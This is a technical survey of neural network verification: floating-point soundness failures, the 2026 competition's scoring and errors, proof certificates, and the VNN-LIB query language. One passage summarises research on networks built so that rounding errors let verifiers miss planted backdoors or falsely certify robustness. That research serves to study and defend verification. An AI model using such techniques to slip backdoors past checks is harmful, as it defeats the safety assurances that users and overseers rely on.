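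Single precision stores numbers between 1 and 2 half as finely as numbers between 0.5 and 1. In the second row, x1 + x2 is above 1, so the program has to round it, and it rounds down at one point and up at the other.

Both points lie in the square of radius 0.1 around (0.8, 0.4). For the query h2 > h1 on that square, the correct verdict over the real numbers is unsatisfiable, but the program in the second row outputs B at (0.71, 0.5). For the query h2 ≥ h1, a solver can correctly return (0.8, 0.5) as a witness, but the same program gives A the higher score there. Running the program on the witness reveals this mismatch immediately, whereas the mismatch with the unsatisfiable verdict goes unnoticed until someone happens to try an input like (0.71, 0.5).

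At radius 0.08, N's margin is at least 0.04, more than 600,000 times the rounding error in the table, so the order of the additions makes no difference. Rounding matters when the smallest margin in the region is about as small as the accumulated error. That error can be much larger in a real network, which performs millions of operations.

### Wrong verdicts on real networks

Solvers also round their own calculations. SMT solvers could in principle model floating-point or real arithmetic exactly, but the ones people use on neural networks are less exact so that they run faster. Mixed-integer solvers work in floating point and do not normally track the rounding error.

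Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested the consequences on MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They took 32 digit images and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs that the tool had proved robust, and changed their brightness until the smallest margin in the ball was barely positive by the tool's calculation. MIPVerify still reported all the altered images as robust. Jia and Rinard then searched each ball for a misclassified input. They repeated the search for five programs that compute a convolution, the main operation in an image classifier, in different ways:

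| Convolution program | Digits, of 32 | Photographs, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The robustness claim turned out to be false in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster than the others but less accurate, accounts for 32 of these. In 18 cases, an input that MIPVerify had placed just on the safe side of the boundary already had the wrong class when the program ran it. Some of the other 238 claims may also be false, because the search could have missed an input. Because the images were deliberately borderline, the experiment does not show how often a proof fails on ordinary ones.

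The incomplete verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the altered ones. Its bounds are looser, so it can prove robustness only when the true margin is well above zero, which leaves room for rounding errors.

This protection can fail if the network comes from someone the user does not trust. Jia and Rinard built a small network that CROWN reported as robust, and found a misclassified input for each of the five programs. To save time, verifiers often merge successive layers whose ReLUs are always on. The merged layer is equivalent to the original layers in exact arithmetic, but the program that runs the network performs different operations, so it rounds differently.

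Zombori and colleagues (2021) also studied networks built to deceive, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. They showed that rounding can make an exact verifier completely miss a backdoor, which is a change of behaviour that an attacker can trigger. They suggested adding a very small perturbation to the network's weights as a defence. This works against their attack, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

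*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that the problem also affects verifiers that control their own rounding. Such a verifier may correctly bound a network's exact output but not that of the deployed program, which depends on its precision and the order of its operations. In one test, MIPVerify missed the networks' backdoors, which depended on the order of operations, and wrongly reported a robust accuracy of 97%.

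### Remedies and their limits

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because the error in the verified radius may be much larger than the difference. Requiring a minimum margin has a similar weakness, because whoever builds the network can multiply all its scores by a large number, which also enlarges the rounding errors.

Using exact fractions would remove the solver's rounding errors, but every step that turns the network into constraints, including the computation of the limits l and u, would also have to be exact. Nobody had shown that this would be fast enough. The result would also hold only for a program that runs the network exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that did this.

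Some incomplete verifiers use a method that needs less computation. They round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the range still contains the true value. The ranges must also allow for rounding in the deployed program, so the proof depends on that program. Switching to the Winograd method or to a 16-bit number format may invalidate the proof. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers to state which programs their proofs cover. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, claim floating-point soundness on ordinary processors but make no such claim for GPUs.

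Changing the network itself can also keep rounding errors from making the solver and the program disagree. Suppose all the network's weights and all the values passed between its layers are multiples of 0.1. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of 0.01. If the accumulated error is always below 0.005, rounding the computed sum to the nearest 0.01 removes it. Binarised networks are an extreme case of this approach. The drawback is that the original network must be replaced with a different one, and researchers had studied robust training for such networks much less than for ordinary ones.

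### How the competition judges an answer

The annual competition gives 10 points for each correct answer and deducts 150 for each wrong one, so one wrong answer cancels out 15 correct ones. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and count a negative total as zero. In 2026, on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of −3,270 points and a score of zero.

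The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they settle disagreements between tools by checking the claimed witness. They compute the outputs themselves with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignore any outputs the tool reports. If the witness is valid, every tool that answered "unsatisfiable" was wrong. If no tool has a valid witness, the claimed proofs count as correct. ACT's 200 claimed proofs on the vision transformers earned it the full score under this rule.

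In 2025 the organisers first noticed that the same witness could produce different outputs on different hardware, and so violate the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the whole competition twice. The seven tools had 62 incorrect results in the main track with no tolerance, and 495 when a witness could miss the specification by up to 0.000001. All 433 additional errors were answers of "unsatisfiable" that had counted as correct under the stricter rule. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, gave 382 of them, and four other tools gave the remaining 51.

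Those 433 answers were not necessarily wrong, because a tolerance enlarges the set of acceptable witnesses and so changes the question. For example, the query on N that requires B to win outright within radius 0.1 of (0.8, 0.4) is unsatisfiable over the real numbers. But if the input may exceed its limits by 0.0001, the point (0.8, 0.5001) becomes acceptable, and B wins there. One tool could prove the original property while another returned a witness to the relaxed query, and Ladner and colleagues point out that both answers could count as correct.

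In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. They ran each input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor and checked the outputs against the original constraints. If the outputs missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its witness could not be used to penalise a tool that had answered "unsatisfiable". Applied to the same query on N, the rule gives:

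| Claimed witness | Inside the square? | Lead of B | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5001) | No | 0.0002 | Rejected |
| (0.8, 0.499) | Yes | −0.002 | Rejected |
| (0.8, 0.49996) | Yes | −0.00008 | Full points, but does not refute a proof |
| (0.71, 0.5) | Yes | 0.00000006, if the program adds x1 and x2 first | Accepted, and refutes a proof |

So contradictory answers can still both earn points, as in the third row. The last row is a more serious case, because a rounding error would override a mathematically correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also has finite precision. Using a single version of it makes borderline results reproducible, but another program could still classify the same witness differently.

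### Incorrect results in 2026

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track:

| Tool | Incorrect | Where | Explanation from the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | A late bug in the code that prepares witnesses made them invalid |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench | None |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere | None |
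| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | None |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu | None |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators | Its "unsatisfiable" answers rest on sampling and are not sound |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | None |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | None |

These numbers include two kinds of failure, false proofs and satisfiable answers without a valid witness. Agate's bug, which its developer has since fixed, affected only witnesses, so its large total is a poor measure of how reliable its proofs are. The other twelve tools had 180 incorrect results and about 24,100 that counted as correct, an error rate of 0.7%. NeuralSAT and nnenum produced 140 of the 180 on the sentence classifiers alone, which suggests a specific fault in each tool rather than general unreliability.

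Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second and had no incorrect results. This means that no other tool found a counterexample to any of its 1,947 proofs in the main track. A false proof would go undetected if every other tool also missed the counterexample.

### Queries with known answers

Two of the benchmarks address this gap. SAT ReLU contains the random logical formulas described earlier, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Edoardo Manino designed it to test verifiers for bugs, as one would test any other software.

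It also tests precision, because a valid witness must set every input to exactly 0 or 1. The expression that enforces this, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), has the value 0.001 at x = 0.999, so a search that stops there has not found a valid witness. SuperSimple's 14 errors on this benchmark brought its score to zero despite 65 correct answers. CORA answered 99 queries correctly and one incorrectly. The organisers did not use the known answers for scoring, although they plan to explore this, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a witness.

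In their 2024 paper on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted witnesses, the designers report that it exposed bugs in leading verifiers, as well as bugs that they had inserted on purpose. The 2026 edition had 60 queries on two networks:

| Tool | Proofs | Witnesses | Incorrect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
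| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark, but its own tool made an error on it. That error outweighed six extra witnesses and kept the tool out of first place. Without the planted witnesses, errors like this could have been accepted as the hardest proofs in the competition.

Another test, which doesn't require known answers, checks that each neuron's value stays within the range given by bound propagation when the network runs on an allowed input. For N at radius 0.08, the upper bound on the score of B is 0.36. If a sample run gave 0.37, the range would be wrong, even if the final verdict was right. ACT checks its ranges against sampled runs in this way.

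These tests can reveal errors only on the queries they contain, so a tool may pass all of them and still give a wrong answer about a user's own network.

### Proofs that another program can check

A solver can also record why no witness exists, in a form that a much simpler program can check. Take N at (0.7, 0.3) with radius 0.1, so that 0.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.8 and 0.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4, and the query h2 ≥ h1. The first neuron is always on, because x1 − x2 is at least 0.2. The second is unstable, and the proof treats its two cases separately:

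- If it is off, the query requires 0 ≥ x1 − x2. Adding the limits x1 ≥ 0.6 and 0.4 ≥ x2 cancels both variables and leaves 0.4 ≥ 0.6, which is false.
- If it is on, the query requires x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ x1 − x2, or 2·x2 ≥ 1. Adding twice the limit 0.4 ≥ x2 leaves 0.8 ≥ 1, which is also false.

The proof is a small tree with one split and two leaves. Each leaf lists numbers to multiply the constraints by so that they add up to a contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. A checker has to multiply and add, which it can do in exact fractions, and confirm that the leaves cover every case. It doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers or whether it rounded along the way, because wrong multipliers would not produce a contradiction.

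*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to produce proofs based on this lemma. The proofs must also justify the limits that the solver derives during its search, such as N's first neuron always being on. In tests on the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases, and producing them added little to the running time.

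Proofs of this kind can also be large, because every split adds a leaf and every leaf needs its own multipliers. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits for its first ACAS Xu property, so such a proof would have had roughly 1.5 million leaves.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, uses a more compact format that records only the tree of on/off cases. Most branch-and-bound verifiers already build this tree, so different tools can produce the same kind of proof. For the example above, the whole proof would be "second neuron off; second neuron on". The checker must show that each leaf is impossible, so the proof is smaller but takes more work to check. If a leaf contains neurons that the verifier never had to split, the checker may have to split them into further cases.

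Many verifiers replace a large network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) divide the proof for such verifiers into two parts. One shows that the simpler network has the property being checked, which existing methods can do. The other shows that the simpler network's possible outputs include all those of the original. The researchers propose the first method for producing a formal proof of this second part, and describe their work as preliminary.

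The competition does not yet require proofs, although its organisers called this a long-term goal in 2025 and 2026. Requiring them would catch a false proof even when no other tool can find the witness. It would not remove the difference between real numbers and floating-point arithmetic, because these proofs are about the network's equations. A checker would rightly accept a proof that B never wins outright within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.4), while a single-precision program could still output B at (0.71, 0.5).

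## A shared language for queries, 2021 to 2026

Thirteen tools can compete on the same query only if they all interpret it the same way. Since 2021, the annual competition has supplied each network as an ONNX file, a widely used format for trained networks, and each query as a text file in a language called VNN-LIB. VNN-LIB 1.0 was easy to parse but had no exact definition. VNN-LIB 2.0 adds an exact definition and can describe several networks in one query, which disagreement and global robustness queries need.

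### VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 takes its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard language for general solvers such as Z3. Names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs, numbered from zero. Operators come first, so `(<= X0 0.88)` means X0 ≤ 0.88. In the form that Roy and colleagues show, the robustness query for N at (0.8, 0.4) with radius 0.08 is:

```
; the square around (0.8, 0.4)
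(assert (and (<= 0.72 X0) (<= X0 0.88)))
(assert (and (<= 0.32 X1) (<= X1 0.48)))

; B scores at least as high as A
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

N is robust at this radius, so a solver should return "unsatisfiable". The query file doesn't identify N. The user passes N's ONNX file to the solver separately, and could use the same query file with N' or any other network with two inputs and two outputs.

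An SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem, whereas VNN-LIB keeps the network in a separate ONNX file so that solvers can work on the same file that a deployed system runs. The meaning of a VNN-LIB query therefore depends on the meaning of the ONNX file, but ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group began writing one for part of ONNX in 2024 and had announced no release date by 2026.

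VNN-LIB 1.0 did not have a formal grammar either. Each developer wrote their own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different languages. Two accounts from 2026 differ on what version 1.0 contained. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues say version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. No official grammar exists to settle the matter. Without a formal meaning for queries, it was also impossible to prove that a solver, or a program that rewrites queries, answers the intended question.

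The language was designed for one network with one input array and one output array. Benchmark designers therefore built into the network whatever they could not write in the query. In LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering a taxiing aircraft, the network's output has to stay close to a linear function of its input. The designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output side, followed by a linear layer, so that the query only has to constrain outputs. A benchmark about power grids has conditions that involve sines and cosines, which the language lacks, so its networks have a second component that calculates how far each prediction violates the physical constraints.

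### Two networks in one file

Researchers used the same workaround for queries about two networks. They combined N and N' in one ONNX file that feeds x1 and x2 to both and returns four outputs. Y0 and Y1 are the scores from N, and Y2 and Y3 are the scores from N'. The solver processes this as an ordinary network with two inputs and four hidden neurons. N and N' disagree where Y0 is above Y1 and Y2 is below Y3, or where Y0 is below Y1 and Y2 is above Y3.

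One of the two drawbacks Roy and colleagues point out is that the solver can no longer share bounds between the copies. The first neuron is the same in N and N', so one range would work for both, and the second neurons differ only by a bias of 0.1. The merged file doesn't record which neurons belong together, so the solver has to compute bounds twice or rediscover the pairs, which differential verification depends on.

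The other drawback is that the solver verifies a merged file that nobody deploys. A proof about that file applies to N and N' only if the merging program copied both correctly. The program may also change the order of additions, which is enough to change N's answer at a near-tie such as (0.71, 0.5).

### From a readable property to a query

Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* gives another reason why people seldom write solver queries by hand: the queries are often extremely large, and one property may need many of them. Several tools therefore let users state a property in a more readable form and then generate the queries automatically. They include DNNV, a Python framework that David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer presented in 2021, and Vehicle, which has its own language for properties.

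*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes Vehicle's translation method and what its developers see as the limits of rival tools. According to them, DNNV and a similar tool, CAISAR, either offer templates to fill in or accept only formulas already close to what a solver can read, and a property may use only one network, and only once.

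In the core language of the paper, the robustness of N at radius 0.08 is:

```
forall (x : Tensor Real [2]).
  not (0.72 <= x[0] and x[0] <= 0.88 and
       0.32 <= x[1] and x[1] <= 0.48)
  or N(x)[0] > N(x)[1]
```

In words, every x is either outside the square or in class A. Vehicle turns this into a search:

1. It negates the property, which turns "for all" into "there is", and records that the original is true if the search finds nothing.
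2. It moves the "not" inwards until only comparisons remain. The result is "x is in the square and N(x)[0] <= N(x)[1]".
3. N appears twice in the formula, so Vehicle creates two copies of the network and notes that the input of each must equal x.
4. It eliminates x, which leaves the condition that the two copies have equal inputs. It then keeps only one copy, because a second would double the number of ReLUs for no benefit.

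What remains is the query from the beginning of this section.

Step 4 can be difficult because a VNN-LIB query may refer only to the values of the declared networks, whereas SMT-LIB allows any number of new variables. Suppose a user describes a situation by two numbers a and b, and the network receives x1 = a + b and x2 = a − b. Vehicle has to solve these equations, which gives a = 0.5·(x1 + x2) and b = 0.5·(x1 − x2), and rewrite every condition on a and b in terms of x1 and x2. This is needed in practice because most networks take rescaled inputs. The method lets users write the ACAS Xu properties in radians and metres per second and include the rescaling in the property.

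Solving for each input separately would take too long because the standard method's work grows with the cube of the number of inputs, reaching about 480 million steps for a digit image with 784 pixels. Vehicle first tries to replace a whole array at once and handles entries separately only if that fails. It translated all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second. For robustness and monotonicity properties, translation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, up to 6,000. When Daggitt and colleagues forced Vehicle to handle every entry separately, even fairly small networks took too long.

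A property can also combine several searches. For example, "N has an input of class B within 0.15 of (0.8, 0.4), but none within 0.08" becomes two queries. The property holds if the solver finds a witness for the larger radius and proves that none exists for the smaller one. But Vehicle rejects properties that put "for all" inside "there is" or the reverse, since no solver for these queries accepts them. The ideal sensitive sample would need such a property, because it is one input that reveals *every* possible alteration of a network.

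Users also have to trust the translation. Daggitt and colleagues argue that each of its steps preserves the meaning of the property, as long as the part that solves equations is correct for the type of number in use. They leave a full formal proof to future work.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

Matthew Daggitt, who also works on Vehicle, announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on 14 December 2025. He reported in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025) that it came with ready-made parsers that ran 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. Roy and colleagues, including Daggitt, later published the theory behind the new version. They also wrote its whole definition in Agda, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs, to make sure its parts fit together.

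A query now consists of the language version, one or more network declarations, and the assertions. A declaration names a network and lists its inputs and outputs, each with a number type and a shape. The user links each network name to an ONNX file when starting the solver, rather than in the query, and the solver matches inputs and outputs by their order. An engineer can therefore export a network again with different internal names and keep the old query.

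A declaration can list several inputs, such as an image and a separate list of facts about it. It can also give a name to a value inside the network. Suppose N's file labels the inputs of its two ReLUs "z". This line inside the declaration makes them available to the assertions:

```
(declare-hidden Z real [2] "z")
```

Adding `(assert (<= Z[1] 0.0))` then restricts the query to inputs for which the second neuron is off. A user could write a second query with `(>= Z[1] 0.0)` to make by hand the split that branch and bound makes automatically.

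Two optional lines relate one network to another:

- `equal-to` means that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file. It suits queries about two runs of one network, such as global robustness.
- `isomorphic-to` means that the two files have the same structure but may have different weights, as after retraining or quantisation.

Both lines let the solver reuse its analysis of one network for the other, without a merged file. They do not change which inputs count as witnesses. A small network that imitates a large one has a different structure, so a query comparing the two would contain neither line.

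### The disagreement query for N and N'

The language does not allow an apostrophe in a name, so N' becomes `Nprime`. This is the complete query for a radius of 0.08:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(declare-network Nprime
  (isomorphic-to N)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [2]))

(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
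(assert (== X[1] U[1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.72) (<= X[0] 0.88)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.32) (<= X[1] 0.48)))

(assert (or
  (and (>= Y[0] Y[1]) (< V[0] V[1]))
  (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (> V[0] V[1]))))
```

The first two assertions give both networks the same input, and the next two keep this input in the square. The last assertion is the disagreement condition of Teuber and colleagues, written out for two classes.

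The answer here is "satisfiable", and the solver must return a value for every declared input. It could return the earlier point (0.8, 0.47) as a witness, once as X and once as U.

Small changes turn this query into others from earlier sections. For 0.1-equivalence, the last assertion becomes a condition that some score differs by more than 0.1, such as `(> (- V[1] Y[1]) 0.1)`. To require agreement only where N is at least 52.5% confident, `(>= (- Y[0] Y[1]) 0.1)` replaces `(>= Y[0] Y[1])` in the first alternative, and the matching condition for B goes in the second. For global robustness, the second declaration uses `equal-to`, and the two equations become limits on the differences, such as `(<= (- X[0] U[0]) 0.05)`.

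### What a query means

Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query as a single question: given the network files, is there an assignment of values to all declared inputs that makes every assertion true? For any proposed assignment, the definition works as follows:

1. Each input variable takes its value from the assignment.
2. Each network computes its outputs, and any named hidden values, from its own inputs.
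3. Each assertion is then either true or false.

The solver can choose only the inputs, because they determine the outputs. It chooses each network's input separately, so the disagreement query needs its first two assertions to make the inputs equal. Without them, a solver could correctly return (0.8, 0.4) for N and (0.8, 0.55) for N', where the classes differ only because the inputs do.

Number types determine which values are possible and what "+" and "<=" do. With `float32`, the query is about single-precision numbers and their rounding. A query that uses `real` must use it throughout. The solver can then treat the networks as exact functions, but the result may be wrong for the program that runs them. Near-ties like those in the previous section can therefore have different correct verdicts under the two types.

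The definition takes the rules for such cases from a *network theory*, as Roy and colleagues call it. This lists everything about a network format that the language relies on, including its number types, the function that each file computes, and when two files have the same structure. A new release of ONNX therefore needs a new network theory but not a new version of VNN-LIB. Until ONNX has a formal definition, however, the exact meaning of a `float32` query depends on whatever account of ONNX arithmetic someone supplies.

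Two rules can make it hard to compare an old network with its replacement. The first is that both sides of a comparison must have the same number type, and the language has no conversions. If the old network takes 32-bit inputs and the new one takes 16-bit inputs, no assertion can set the two inputs equal. An engineer can declare everything as `real`, but then the query no longer covers rounding, which may be the main difference between the two networks. The second rule is that a solver should reject network files that use different versions of ONNX's set of operations. An engineer may have to export the old network again, in which case the solver checks a different file from the one in use. The designers are discussing how to relax the second rule.

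### What the language leaves out

Assertions cannot contain "for all" or "there is", so the only search is over the declared inputs. They cannot contain "not" either, so the user has to write `(<= a b)` for "a is not greater than b".

The grammar also has no command to minimise or maximise a quantity. To find N's minimal distortion at (0.8, 0.4), another program has to repeatedly change the four limits and call the solver, as in the binary search described earlier. The grammar also cannot express queries that count witnesses.

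The arithmetic consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Softmax, sines and cosines still have to go inside a network. An L2 ball is possible, because multiplication can express squares, but few solvers accept such constraints. An L1 ball is awkward because the author cannot introduce a new variable for each absolute value. Around (0.8, 0.4) it takes four inequalities, one for each combination of signs:

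±(x1 − 0.8) ± (x2 − 0.4) ≤ ε

For an image with 784 pixels, the same method needs 2⁷⁸⁴ inequalities. Version 2.0 accepts several networks, so the author could instead declare a small extra network that takes the same input and computes the distance with ReLUs.

There is also no standard format for proofs. A solver returns the word "unsatisfiable", and any evidence for that result comes in the solver's own format. Roy and colleagues mention proposals to add a common proof format and support for a network's derivatives in a later version.

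Solvers don't have to support the whole language. The standard defines smaller versions of it, and a solver can use a standard command to report, for example, that it accepts only queries about a single network.

### Adoption in the 2026 competition

The competition had 30 benchmarks in two tracks. The regular track contained the 24 that at least half of the participants had voted for, and the extended track contained the other six. All the regular benchmarks and two of the extended ones came in both versions of the language. The other four extended benchmarks came only in version 2.0.

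Ladner and colleagues describe the new format as widely adopted. They add that tools handled most of the version 2.0 files and went back to version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not recognize. The regular track therefore shows that benchmark designers adopted the language, but not how well the solvers support it. Only the four benchmarks without a version 1.0 file, with 200 of the competition's 3,618 queries, required tools to read the new language. Even in the new format, LinearizeNN and the power-grid benchmark keep the old workaround of describing networks with extra parts.

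With at most 100 points per benchmark, the highest possible totals were 2,400 and 600:

| Tool | Regular track | Extended track |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 600.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 574.0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 478.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | – |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 271.3 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 158.0 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 178.0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | – |
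| nnenum | 489.3 | – |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | – |
| Agate | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN lost only 56 points in the regular track. Nearly all of them were on the vision transformers and SoundnessBench. Some of the empty cells reflect choices by the developers. NeuralSAT entered only the regular track, and SobolBox reads only version 1.0.

Tools gave contradictory answers on the adaptive cruise control benchmark, one of those that needed version 2.0. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries, 34 as unsatisfiable and 16 as satisfiable. Vibecheck and PyRAT each had 17 satisfiable answers that counted as correct. At least one query must therefore have received full points for both verdicts, probably because the organisers allowed tiny errors in a witness's output.

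### Queries about two networks or two runs

Two of the new benchmarks, `isomorphic_acasxu_2026` and `monotonic_acasxu_2026`, use the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each has 50 queries, with about 100 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues describe neither, explaining that they had not yet received descriptions of some benchmarks. The names suggest that the first compares networks with the same structure but different weights, and that the second tests whether an output always moves in one direction as an input grows, which takes two runs of one network. The first lists 50 networks, but ACAS Xu has only 45, so some are probably altered copies.

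| Tool | Isomorphic: proofs | Isomorphic: witnesses | Monotonic: proofs | Monotonic: witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 0 | 50 |

No tool gave an answer that the organisers judged incorrect. On the isomorphic benchmark, the tools differ mainly in how many proofs they found. α,β-CROWN had a perfect score on both this benchmark and the ordinary ACAS Xu queries. Vibecheck and PyRAT answered all 186 ordinary queries and CORA answered 184, but these three tools answered only 64% to 80% of the isomorphic queries. This suggests that adding a second network makes verification harder even when the networks are this small, though the properties themselves may also be harder.

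PyRAT's developers say its zonotopes let it handle relations between inputs and between networks. VeryDiff, the specialised tool for comparing two networks, did not take part, so the results do not show whether general verifiers have caught up with differential ones on such queries.

All 50 monotonic queries had a witness, and four of the five tools found every one. The benchmark therefore tests whether a tool can read a query about two runs and find a counterexample, but not whether it can prove that a network is monotonic.
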